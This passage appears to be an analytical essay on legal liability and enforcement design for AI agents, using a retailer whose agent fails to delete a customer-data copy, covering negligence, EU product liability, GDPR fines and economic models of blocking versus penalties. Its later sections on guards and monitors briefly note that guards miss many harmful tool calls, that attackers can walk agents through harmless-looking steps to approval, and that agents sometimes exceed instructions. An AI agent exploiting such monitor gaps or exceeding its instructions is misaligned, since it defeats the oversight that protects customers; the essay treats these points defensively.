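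The ruling has limited weight. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and the lawyer Barry Sookman, in his commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), sees it as a small step from earlier cases on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada also didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked or provide a copy of the contract terms it relied on. A company that gave a tribunal its terms and its chatbot's test results might do better.

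The retailer's customer could use the same reasoning if the support agent had written to them that the copy was gone and they had lost money by relying on that message. In the version where the agent misleads only the manager, the customer hasn't relied on anything the agent said.

### Negligence and the defence of autonomy

Negligence covers more than false statements, and the manager, the retailer and the vendor can all be liable for it. In California, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to *AB 316 (Krell)*, the state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI. The customer would have to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a kind of damage that the law compensates.

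Courts in common-law countries seldom hold people liable for failing to help a stranger. The retailer cannot rely on that rule, because its own agent made the copy, and someone who creates a danger usually has to take care to control it. The customer could also argue that the fault was the retailer's own act of running an agent that makes copies without arranging for anyone to check the folder. The agent's omission would then be only how the retailer's carelessness caused harm.

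Blycha and colleagues cite Australian, British, Canadian and American authorities for the rule that the kind of harm must be foreseeable, not the precise way it comes about. Under that rule, it would not be enough for the retailer to show that it could not have predicted this particular omission. They argue that companies ought to know about such harm because there are published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions. They apply the same reasoning to directors whose staff use agents without approval, since that practice is now widespread. These are arguments from general principles, and a court could still find a particular failure too remote.

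The California Legislature's *AB 316*, in force since the start of 2026, bars defendants from answering such a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code, which applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it covers all three parties in the retailer's case.

The provision does not make anyone liable by itself. The customer must still prove negligence or some other ground, and defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability or point to other people's fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow but targeted. It would bar a vendor from arguing that its model had decided on its own to skip the deletion, but the court would still have to hear an argument that nobody could have foreseen the omission after a thousand successful tests. Both arguments rely on much the same facts,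 so the law may change how defendants present their case more than the result. The provision should apply to omissions as well as acts, because a failure to delete can cause harm.

California's lawsuit of November 2026 against the OpenAI Foundation is a larger test of developers' duties. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges, but has not yet proved, that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it made misleading statements about safety. Much of the complaint therefore concerns what OpenAI failed to do, although its agents also allegedly carried out attacks.

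### Vicarious liability and *Mobley v. Workday*

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The injured person has to prove the employee's wrong and its connection with the job. The wrong can be a failure to act. If the manager had a list of overdue copies and carelessly ignored it, the retailer would be liable.

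The doctrine requires a person who has committed a wrong, so it does not fit an omission by an AI agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, even when they malfunction unexpectedly. A retailer that was itself careful would therefore have to pay if a clerk negligently left the file in the folder, but if an AI agent left it there, the customer would need to show that the retailer's own arrangements were careless. Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should owe less care because they use an AI agent, which would count against this difference, but the doctrine in its usual form preserves it.

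Agency law can also make a vendor liable when its customers delegate part of their work to it. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. As Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through the platform and received only rejections, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

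Workday replied that it was not Mobley's prospective employer. But Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains that American discrimination statutes count an employer's agent as an employer, and in 2024 the court let the case continue on that basis. The "agent" here is the company Workday, not its software. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the court found it plausible that employers had delegated their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday. Mobley's surviving claims allege "disparate impact", meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, so he has to prove the effect and Workday's role in it, but not intent to discriminate.

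In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age claim. Duane Morris reports in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the court's order of 22 June 2026 allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. The order also allowed one applicant's disability claim to continue but dismissed a race claim that another applicant had added without permission. Neither order decided whether the tools discriminated. *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that Workday told ITPro its customers keep full control of hiring and its tools do not make the decisions.

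The retailer's customer could not simply rely on this theory, because it depends on the wording of employment statutes and because rejecting an application is a decision rather than an omission. Still, a vendor whose software takes over a regulated task for its customers has reason to check whether the statute governing that task also covers agents.

### Product liability for software in the EU

The most direct way for an injured person to claim against a vendor is under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law. It explicitly defines software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, and it treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the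 safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The directive also covers makers of defective components, importers, and companies that substantially modify a product and then put it into service. A retailer that only uses the vendor's agent is not among them. But the directive counts a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, so a retailer that wrote its own agent software could be liable for it.

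Several rules help claimants who cannot inspect the software. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question. Leaving out legally required logging counts as such a breach. In a technically complex case, a claimant who would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect, or to prove that the defect caused the damage, has to show only that it is likely. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions.

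A product's failure to act can count as a defect. According to the directive's preamble, if a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm's is, courts should take into account its failure to do so. Manufacturers can also be liable for not supplying necessary security updates. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, and a warning does not make a defective product safe. The manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same if a thief exploits the defect. A contract cannot limit that liability either, so the caps in a vendor's standard terms would affect only what the retailer can recover.

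The obstacle for the retailer's customer is the list of damage that the directive covers:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except property used only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

The directive's preamble distinguishes data leaks from the destruction of data, and states that a privacy infringement or a purely financial loss does not by itself create liability under the directive. Oddly, a customer could therefore claim the cost of restoring family photographs that a defective agent erased, but would have no claim under the directive if the agent failed to erase their address, unless the leftover copy led to an injury or damaged property.

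The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a correction to the original text extended the rules to include that day. An agent that the vendor released in the summer would still fall under the old law, but it would count as a new product if it were substantially modified, including through an update.

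National parliaments had to write the directive into their own law by the same date, and many were late. With fewer than four months left, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress. Germany published its act on 27 October. In November, a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill that would apply only from 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), though the responsible department had said it would meet the deadline.

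The delay matters because a directive does not by itself impose duties on one private party towards another. In a country without a new act, a customer would have to rely on the older national law, which the courts must read in line with the directive as far as they can.

National versions also differ in useful details. The law firm A&O Shearman reports in *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) that German courts will be able to order disclosure from companies outside the lawsuit, including software and service providers. A customer suing the vendor could therefore ask the court for the retailer's logs, which might show whether the model received the instruction to delete.

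Britain has not followed yet, but the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed similar treatment of software in October 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date of the Commission's final report, after which the government would decide whether to legislate.

### The withdrawn directive and the AI Act

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. That would have suited a missed deletion, where the customer may be able to show that the retailer was careless but not how the carelessness affected the model. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

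Lawmakers have since returned to the question. In an October interview, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps that the withdrawal left and the case for a new European approach. Later that month, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers were split over bringing liability rules back.

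Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree that Italy adopted on its own and that has been in force since 30 September 2026. It gives people harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the defendant's liability insurer. It also makes it a crime to omit mandatory safeguards or human oversight for a high-risk AI system in a way that endangers life or safety.

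Much of the EU's AI Act consists of duties to act, divided between the provider, usually the developer, and the deployer. The provider of a high-risk system must assess its risks, build it to log events automatically, and keep monitoring it after release. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it runs, and retain any logs it controls for at least six months. A regulator can penalise either party for neglecting its duties without having to prove that anyone was harmed.

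These high-risk duties do not apply yet. Mondaq reports that an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that traces parcels probably falls outside both groups, so the retailer may never have these duties. The customer then could not rely on the presumption of a defect that follows from missing mandatory logs, unless another law required the logs.

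### Data-protection penalties for the retailer

If the retailer serves customers in the EU, the GDPR already imposes duties on it that are fairly similar to its own rules. These duties fall mainly on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The retailer is the controller, whichever software it uses. It may not keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose for using the data requires, and it must be able to show that it complies. Because the law places these duties on the retailer itself, a regulator does not need to attribute the agent's omission to anyone.

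The 24-hour limit is the retailer's own, so a copy that is still there on Tuesday at eleven does not necessarily break the law. But the limit would be good evidence of how long the retailer needed the copy, and a delay of a few weeks would be hard to defend. The legal duty to notify also differs from the retailer's version. The 72-hour limit in the GDPR as adopted in 2016 is for telling the regulator about a data breach. The controller must tell the affected people without undue delay, but generally only if the breach is likely to put them at high risk.

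The maximum fine for breaking the basic principles, including the limit on storage, is €20 million or four percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A retailer with a turnover of €1 billion could in theory be fined €40 million. The maximum for failing to report a data breach is half as high. One forgotten copy would lead to a much smaller fine, if any, but thousands of copies left by the same faulty arrangement would be more serious.

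The EU's Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that a regulator may fine a company only for an intentional or negligent infringement, but does not have to identify the employee responsible. The retailer could therefore defend itself by showing that it had checked the folder with proper care, but not merely by showing that none of its managers was personally at fault.

The regulation also entitles people to compensation for financial loss and for distress. The controller must pay unless it proves it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, for example, the vendor may be a "processor", which handles data on the retailer's behalf. A processor is liable only if it broke one of its own duties or acted against the controller's lawful instructions. If the model did not follow an instruction to delete data, the customer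 could argue that the vendor acted against that instruction, but it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

### Losses that remain with the customer or the retailer

The customer's legal position depends on what happened to the copy. The table covers cases where the customer lives in the EU, the new product liability rules apply and the model skipped an instruction it had received.

| What happened to the copy | Claim against the retailer | Claim against the vendor |
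|---|---|---|
| Nobody opened it | None without damage, though a regulator could act | None |
| A stranger read the address, and the customer fears misuse | GDPR compensation, if the fear is well founded | None for a defective product, unless the fear causes a medically recognised illness |
| A fraudster used the details to take $5,000 | GDPR compensation, possibly negligence | Probably none for a defective product; perhaps under the GDPR if the vendor was a processor |
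| A stalker used the address and injured the customer | GDPR compensation, possibly negligence | Product liability, if the customer can prove a defect and its causal role |

Even in the last case, the vendor could argue that the public is not entitled to expect an agent to follow every instruction, or that the retailer's missing check was the real cause. The first argument would probably weaken as agents become more reliable. The second would not reduce what the vendor owed the customer if the court found that a defect had also contributed.

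A customer has almost no grounds to sue over a copy that nobody has opened. In a 2024 case against the electronics retailer MediaMarktSaturn, a shop had briefly handed a customer's documents to the wrong person. The Court of Justice held that a purely hypothetical fear of misuse was not damage if that person had never learned what the documents contained. American federal courts take a similar approach. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau's files wrongly marked people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court let those whose reports had gone to other companies claim damages, but not the 6,332 whose files had stayed with the bureau. Until someone opens the copy, enforcement therefore depends on a regulator, which may never learn that the copy exists.

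The fraud victim in the table would be worse off outside the EU if the local law had no equivalent of the GDPR's right to compensation. The customer would have to prove negligence, and courts are often reluctant to award damages for lost money without an injury or damaged property. If the retailer and the vendor had both taken reasonable care, the customer would normally bear the $5,000 loss, which would be a practical effect of Matthias's responsibility gap whether or not anyone deserved blame.

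The retailer may also be unable to pass its own losses on. Only natural persons can claim under the product liability directive, so the retailer cannot use it to recover a fine, the cost of an investigation or business lost when customers leave. It has to rely on its contract with the vendor, and where the law does not allow companies to pass on fines, the retailer would have to pay the fine even if the vendor had agreed to indemnify it.

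If nobody can trace an agent to an owner, the victim may have no one to sue. The product liability directive allows EU countries to set up compensation schemes for victims who cannot find a liable party, preferably without public money. But such a scheme would cover only people harmed by a defective product in one of the ways the directive lists, so a customer who had lost only money or privacy would get nothing.

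## Choosing between blocking and penalties: costs, odds and irreversible harm

A company has less reason to prevent a failure if it expects to escape the resulting claim or pay only part of it. Its incentive depends on the chance that someone traces the failure to the company, the size of the payment and how much money the company has. Blocking avoids these uncertainties, but it can also stop legitimate work.

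### The expected penalty

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumes that people offend if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in another way. If p is the chance of conviction and f is the punishment expressed in money, someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk compares the gain with p × f, as Lampson's burglar did.

Becker did not aim to prevent every offence, because prevention costs money too. He adds up the losses to society as

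L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O

where O is the number of offences, D is the net damage they do, and C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term is the cost of punishment. A fine only moves money from one party to another, so b is about zero. Prison costs society more than it costs the prisoner, so b is greater than one. The best policy is the one that makes L smallest, even if some offences go unpunished.

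Suppose the retailer faces a 2 percent chance each quarter that a missed deletion causes €50,000 of harm. A better check of the folder would cut that chance to 0.2 percent and the expected harm from €1,000 to €100, so the check is worth buying for up to €900 a quarter.

If investigators traced every failure and the fine equalled the harm, the retailer would save the same €900 and make the right decision. But suppose they trace only 30 percent of failures. The expected fine is then:

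without the check: 0.02 × 0.3 × €50,000 = €300

with the check: 0.002 × 0.3 × €50,000 = €30

The retailer would now spend at most €270, so it would turn down a €500 check that prevents €900 of expected harm. To restore the full incentive, the fine must equal the harm divided by the chance of tracing it: €50,000 / 0.3, or about €166,667.

Under this formula, an enforcer can save money on detection by raising the fine. Becker shows that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few and punish them severely. He thinks this helps to explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh sentences with a low chance of capture. One drawback of severe punishment is that judges and juries may refuse to convict.

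Becker also cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, which found that the chance of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of the punishment. In his model, this means that the offenders liked taking risks. If the retailer's managers did too, a 30 percent chance of paying a €166,667 fine would deter them less than a €50,000 fine they were certain to pay.

A large fine also makes it more profitable to hide failures. If the retailer kept worse logs, so that investigators traced 20 percent of failures instead of 30, it would save about €333 a quarter in expected fines. Logging therefore needs its own rule, and blocking is a good way to enforce it because a monitor can block any tool call it cannot record.

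### Shavell's four considerations

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1983) names four considerations for choosing between liability after an accident and safety regulation in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. A safety regulation requires precautions whether or not anyone has come to harm. For example, it could require every company to put a timer on its transfer folders or a monitor on its agents.

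The retailer knows how long its couriers need a copy and when its agents' sessions end. A regulator doesn't, so a single rule for all companies would demand too much of some and too little of others. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) attributes the failings of regulation to this lack of knowledge. This is a reason to let the retailer set its own deletion rule and make it pay for failures. The reason is weaker for card numbers, which have a known format and are dangerous to leak from any company.

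For the deletion rule, the chance of escaping a lawsuit supports the opposite choice. A missed deletion leaves so little trace that even 30 percent may be too high an estimate of the chance of detection, and a customer who never learns that a copy remains won't sue.

Shavell (2012) finds that the negligence rule has a built-in advantage over regulation in running costs, because a court examines a company's conduct only after harm has occurred. With a 2 percent chance of harm per quarter, a court would investigate about once in fifty quarters, while a quarterly inspector would make fifty visits. The court can therefore examine its one case in more detail. This advantage shrinks if a program can inspect the folder at almost no cost, and it disappears if the harm goes unnoticed, since no investigation begins.

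Shavell concluded in his 1983 article on liability and regulation that actual practice follows these considerations fairly well. Societies leave most ordinary accidents to liability and regulate serious hazards to health and the environment in advance. One forgotten address resembles an ordinary accident, but an agent that could export the whole customer database is closer to a serious hazard, especially if the retailer could never pay for the damage.

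### A fine larger than the retailer's assets

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examines what happens when an injurer can't pay. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because that is the most they can lose. If the retailer has only €100,000, a fine of €166,667 works like a fine of €100,000. The retailer would spend up to

(0.02 − 0.002) × 0.3 × €100,000 = €540

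on the check. It would not buy a check that costs between €540 and €900, although the check is worth the money, and raising the fine would change nothing.

| Chance that investigators trace a failure | Fine | Retailer's assets | Most it would spend on the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | €50,000 | Enough to pay | €900 |
| 30% | €50,000 | Enough to pay | €270 |
| 30% | €166,667 | Enough to pay | €900 |
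| 30% | €166,667 | €100,000 | €540 |
| 50% | €100,000 | €100,000 | €900 |

The last row shows that if better records let investigators trace half of the failures, the necessary fine would fall to €100,000, which the retailer could only just pay. Becker's advice to spend less on detection therefore fails for a company with limited assets.

A negligence rule narrows the gap a little because a retailer that takes proper care owes nothing. The check therefore saves the retailer the whole expected fine of 0.02 × 0.3 × €100,000, or €600.

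Shavell points out that limited assets also lead companies to take on too much risky work. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it would never have to pay most of them. Similarly, the retailer might run export agents that are not worth their risk to customers.

### Closing the gap with a gate, insurance or a deposit

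Suppose the check costs €700 a quarter, which is too much for the retailer with €100,000. A regulator could withhold permission to export until the retailer installs the check. If the agents are worth €5,000 a quarter to the retailer, it will pay the €700. Neither the chance of tracing a failure nor the retailer's assets affects this decision. However, the regulator has to know which check to require, and someone still has to see whether it works once the retailer has installed it.

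Compulsory insurance could also close the gap. If the law allows an insurer to cover the full €166,667, a fair premium would equal the expected payment:

without the check: 0.02 × 0.3 × €166,667 = €1,000

with the check: 0.002 × 0.3 × €166,667 = €100

The check would then save the retailer €900 in premiums. If the policy covered only €50,000, the check would save it €270, so the required cover has to be large enough to account for failures that nobody traces.

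The law would probably have to make the insurance compulsory, because part of the premium covers losses the buyer would never have paid. In Shavell's example, that part is seven-tenths for someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability. For the retailer, it is four-tenths.

If the insurer can't see whether the retailer runs the check, the premium will be the same either way, and a fully insured retailer has no reason to take any care. That is worse than having no insurance, because an uninsured retailer would spend €540 on care. The insurer could avoid this by making the daily check results a condition of cover.

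The third option is a deposit from the retailer instead of the agent. The regulator could require it to hold €166,667 before running export agents. If the owners add the missing €66,667, the retailer again has a €900 incentive to take care. If they can't, it has to stop using the agents, even though they bring in €5,000 a quarter and would cause only €100 of expected harm with the check in place.

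*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) models a rule that companies must hold a minimum amount of assets to take part in an activity. The rule keeps out poor companies that would be careless, but also some that should take part because their gains exceed the harm. In the model, the best minimum is always lower than the full harm. Shavell finds compulsory insurance better than the asset requirement if insurers can observe how careful companies are, and possibly worse if they can't.

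### Using both when the standard is uncertain

A company that can pay damages in full and expects to be traced every time may still take too much or too little care if it doesn't know what a court will require. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, use this problem to show why liability and advance rules can complement each other.

Their 1987 working paper gives the reasoning. A company chooses a level of precaution x to minimise

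C(x) + A(x) × R(x)

where C is the cost of precaution, A is the expected cost of accidents, and R is the chance that a court will find the precaution inadequate. More precaution reduces both A and R. The chance of escaping liability anyway makes the company less careful than it should be, while the hope of reducing R makes it more careful. Either effect can win.

Suppose a daily check costs €700 and reduces the retailer's expected harm from €1,000 to €100, as before, but investigators now trace every failure. If the retailer knows that a court would require the check, it pays €700 to avoid €1,000 of expected liability. If it thinks there is an even chance that the court would excuse the lack of a check, its expected liability without one is only €500, so it skips the check.

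The retailer can also buy too much prevention. Suppose it is sure that a court would punish having no check and thinks there is an even chance that the court would also find a daily check inadequate. An hourly check costs €40 more than a daily one, would satisfy any court and prevents another €25 of expected harm. The retailer buys the hourly check because it reduces expected liability by €50, even though the extra cost to society exceeds the benefit.

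Their formula implies that people tend to take too little care when uncertainty is great and too much when it is slight. The working paper gives genetic engineering as an example of great uncertainty and car accidents as an example of slight uncertainty. AI agents are probably closer to genetic engineering as it was then, since courts have had few chances to decide how often a company should check an agent's work. A rule requiring daily checks would prevent the retailer's first mistake.

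Kolstad and colleagues conclude that when liability also applies, the advance rule should be less strict than if it were the only safeguard. A regulator could therefore set a modest minimum standard for every transfer folder and leave liability to push companies with riskier data to do more. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later found in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* that the proof needed one more assumption, which they describe as mild.

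Another reason to combine the two is that money can't always make up for the harm. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* considers victims who can be only partly compensated, for example after a death or serious injury, and who can affect their own exposure to the risk. It finds that negligence liability alone is inefficient for such victims and that the best policy may add advance regulation. The customer whose leaked address lets a stalker find them is one of these victims.

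### Thousands of breaches before the first audit

These models mostly cover one accident at a time, but agents work much faster than the clerks they replace. If the retailer's agents make 1,000 exports a day and an auditor checks once a week, up to 7,000 exports could break a prohibition before the first check. For the deletion rule, the auditor could find about 6,000 overdue copies, because copies made on the last day would still be within their deadline.

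More frequent audits have a limited benefit. Even a program that checks each copy the moment its 24 hours run out can't find a failure until a day after the first export, when another 1,000 copies already exist. The retailer could shorten the deadline. It could also use a gate whenever it changes the model or the instructions, allowing twenty exports, waiting a day to see whether the agents delete the copies, and only then allowing the rest.

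Fines also stop deterring sooner when violations happen quickly. If the fine is €100 per copy, the first 1,000 copies use up all the money of a retailer with €100,000. The threat of further fines then gives it no reason to prevent the next 5,000, so a regulator would do better to suspend the exports.

Agents that run on the same model can also fail together. Suppose each leftover copy causes €500 of harm on average, and each of 1,000 daily exports has a 1 percent chance of leaving one behind. If the failures are independent, about ten copies remain each day, rarely more than twenty, and the retailer can pay for the €5,000 of harm. But suppose all the agents share a fault that appears on one day in a hundred and affects every export. The harm still averages €5,000 a day, but it comes as a single loss of €500,000. The retailer can pay only €100,000 of that, so it pays an average of €1,000 a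 day, a fifth of the harm.

The problem is larger for a vendor whose model runs at thousands of companies, and for an insurer that covers many of them and receives all the claims at once. Blocking can fail in the same way if the monitor uses the agent's model, since both may miss the same thing. A monitor that looks up a written policy doesn't share the model's faults, though an error in the policy would also affect every agent.

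### Harm that nobody can undo

A fine can make the retailer more careful next time, but it can't make a leaked card number secret again. The case for blocking is therefore strongest when an action is irreversible. Let q be the chance that a proposed action breaks a rule, H the harm if the monitor allows a breach, and B the loss if it refuses a legitimate action. Refusal is the better choice if

q × H > (1 − q) × B

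If a leaked card number costs €5,000 and a wrongly refused export costs €5 of staff time, the monitor should refuse any export with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of containing a card number. If the mistake is a wrong delivery date that staff can correct for €20, the monitor should refuse only when the chance of a mistake is above 20 percent.

The retailer can lower H by making more actions reversible. Patil, Zhang and colleagues proposed this in *GoEX* (2024), which describes a system that runs the actions a language model produces. They argue that people often find it easier to judge an action after seeing its result than in advance. To make judging afterwards safe, the system lets people undo an action and limits the damage it can do in the meantime.

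The retailer could hold each email for ten minutes before sending it, or give the courier, instead of a file, a link that staff can cancel. The agent could save the old delivery date before changing it. It could then work without waiting for approval, and a person could review the results and reverse the bad ones.

Undoing an action is a middle course between blocking and penalties, but it works only if someone notices the mistake before its effects spread. Once the courier has opened the link, cancelling the link doesn't recover the address. Undoing also doesn't help with omissions, such as a missed notice to a customer, because there is no action to reverse.

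Making deletions reversible can even conflict with the deletion rule, because the system has to keep the data somewhere, which the rule forbids. The retailer could have the agent move the copy to a hidden folder after 20 hours and have the storage system permanently erase it after 24. This leaves four hours to recover a file that the courier still needs, while still meeting the retailer's deadline.

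### What blocking costs

A simple policy check, like the one Joshi and colleagues built, adds negligible delay. Accuracy is a bigger problem when a rule requires interpretation and a company uses another AI model to judge the agent's actions.

Koch collects several results on guards of this kind and treats them as a sign of where progress is heading, not as settled evidence. In the *ToolSafe* study, guards that checked each step reduced harmful tool calls under attack by 65 percent on average. Agents also completed about 10 percent more of their legitimate tasks, so a good guard doesn't always get in the way of useful work. But about a third of the harmful calls still went through, which may be acceptable when the harm is a wrong delivery date but not when card numbers are at risk.

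*WebGuard* found that leading models without special safeguards recognised fewer than 60 percent of high-risk actions on websites. These studies predate Koch's 2026 paper, and newer models may do better. The retailer would still need to test a guard on its own tasks, counting both the breaches the guard misses and the legitimate calls it refuses.

Even an accurate guard can produce mostly false alarms if breaches are rare. Suppose one export in 1,000 contains a card number and the guard is right 99 percent of the time. In every 1,000 exports, it would typically stop the bad one and about ten good ones. Staff who get used to overriding the false alarms may soon release a bad export too.

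False alarms also attract more attention than missed breaches. Lampson observes that people notice at once when they have too little access, because they can't do their work, but nobody notices too much access until an audit or an attack. Managers who hear only the complaints will tend to loosen the rules. Koch also warns that people will bypass safety measures that make a system unusable.

Asking a person to approve each action takes far more time than an automatic check. If the retailer's staff spent two minutes on each of 1,000 daily exports, the reviews would take more than 33 hours a day, which would require at least five people working eight-hour days. At twenty seconds each, one person could review them all in under six hours, but would probably approve almost everything without much thought.

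Kaptein and colleagues describe this problem in general terms. A large group of agents makes more requests than people can properly review, and a tired reviewer with a long record to read may become a "rubber stamp". An attacker could also lead an agent to the approval point through steps that each look harmless. Kaptein and colleagues recommend asking for approval selectively and showing the reviewer the relevant part of the agent's history. If the monitor referred only the 50 most unusual exports each day, reviewing them for two minutes each would take 100 minutes.

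The retailer can reduce all of these costs by limiting the agent's tools and access. In Koch's purchasing example, a list of approved vendors is much easier to enforce if the agent has only purchasing tools and limited credentials. A support agent that can retrieve only a name, an address and an order number needs no guard to check its exports for card numbers.

### Matching rules to methods

The table applies these considerations to the kinds of rules the retailer might have. The penalties fall on the retailer or on a manager who could have prevented the failure.

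| Kind of rule | Example | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise prohibition, irreversible harm | Never send card numbers outside the company | Blocking | A fine comes too late, and a false refusal costs little |
| Prohibition that needs judgement | Send the courier no more than it needs | Block the clear cases, refer doubtful ones to a person, audit a sample | A guard makes mistakes, and people cannot review everything |
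| Prohibition, reversible harm | Do not change a delivery date without the customer's request | Allow with undo, then audit with penalties for repeated failures | Refusals would cost more than corrections |
| Duty that must come before an action | Set an expiry time before exporting | Gate | The agent can break the rule only by taking an action that the monitor can refuse |
| Duty with a deadline that software can perform | Delete the copy within 24 hours | Automatic deletion, a check at the deadline, penalties | Software catches most omissions, and penalties give someone a reason to find the rest |
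| Duty with a deadline that needs judgement | Tell the customer within 72 hours if the export goes wrong | A named person, an alarm, audit with penalties | No monitor can recognise every fault or explain it |
| Duty whose breach could cost more than the company owns | Erase exports of the whole customer database | Gate on the precautions, insurance with visible checks, audit with penalties | A fine alone is limited by the company's assets |
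| Any duty in a system that has just changed | Delete copies after a change of model | Gate that allows a few exports first, then more as checks succeed | A shared fault could otherwise leave up to 1,000 copies behind in a day |
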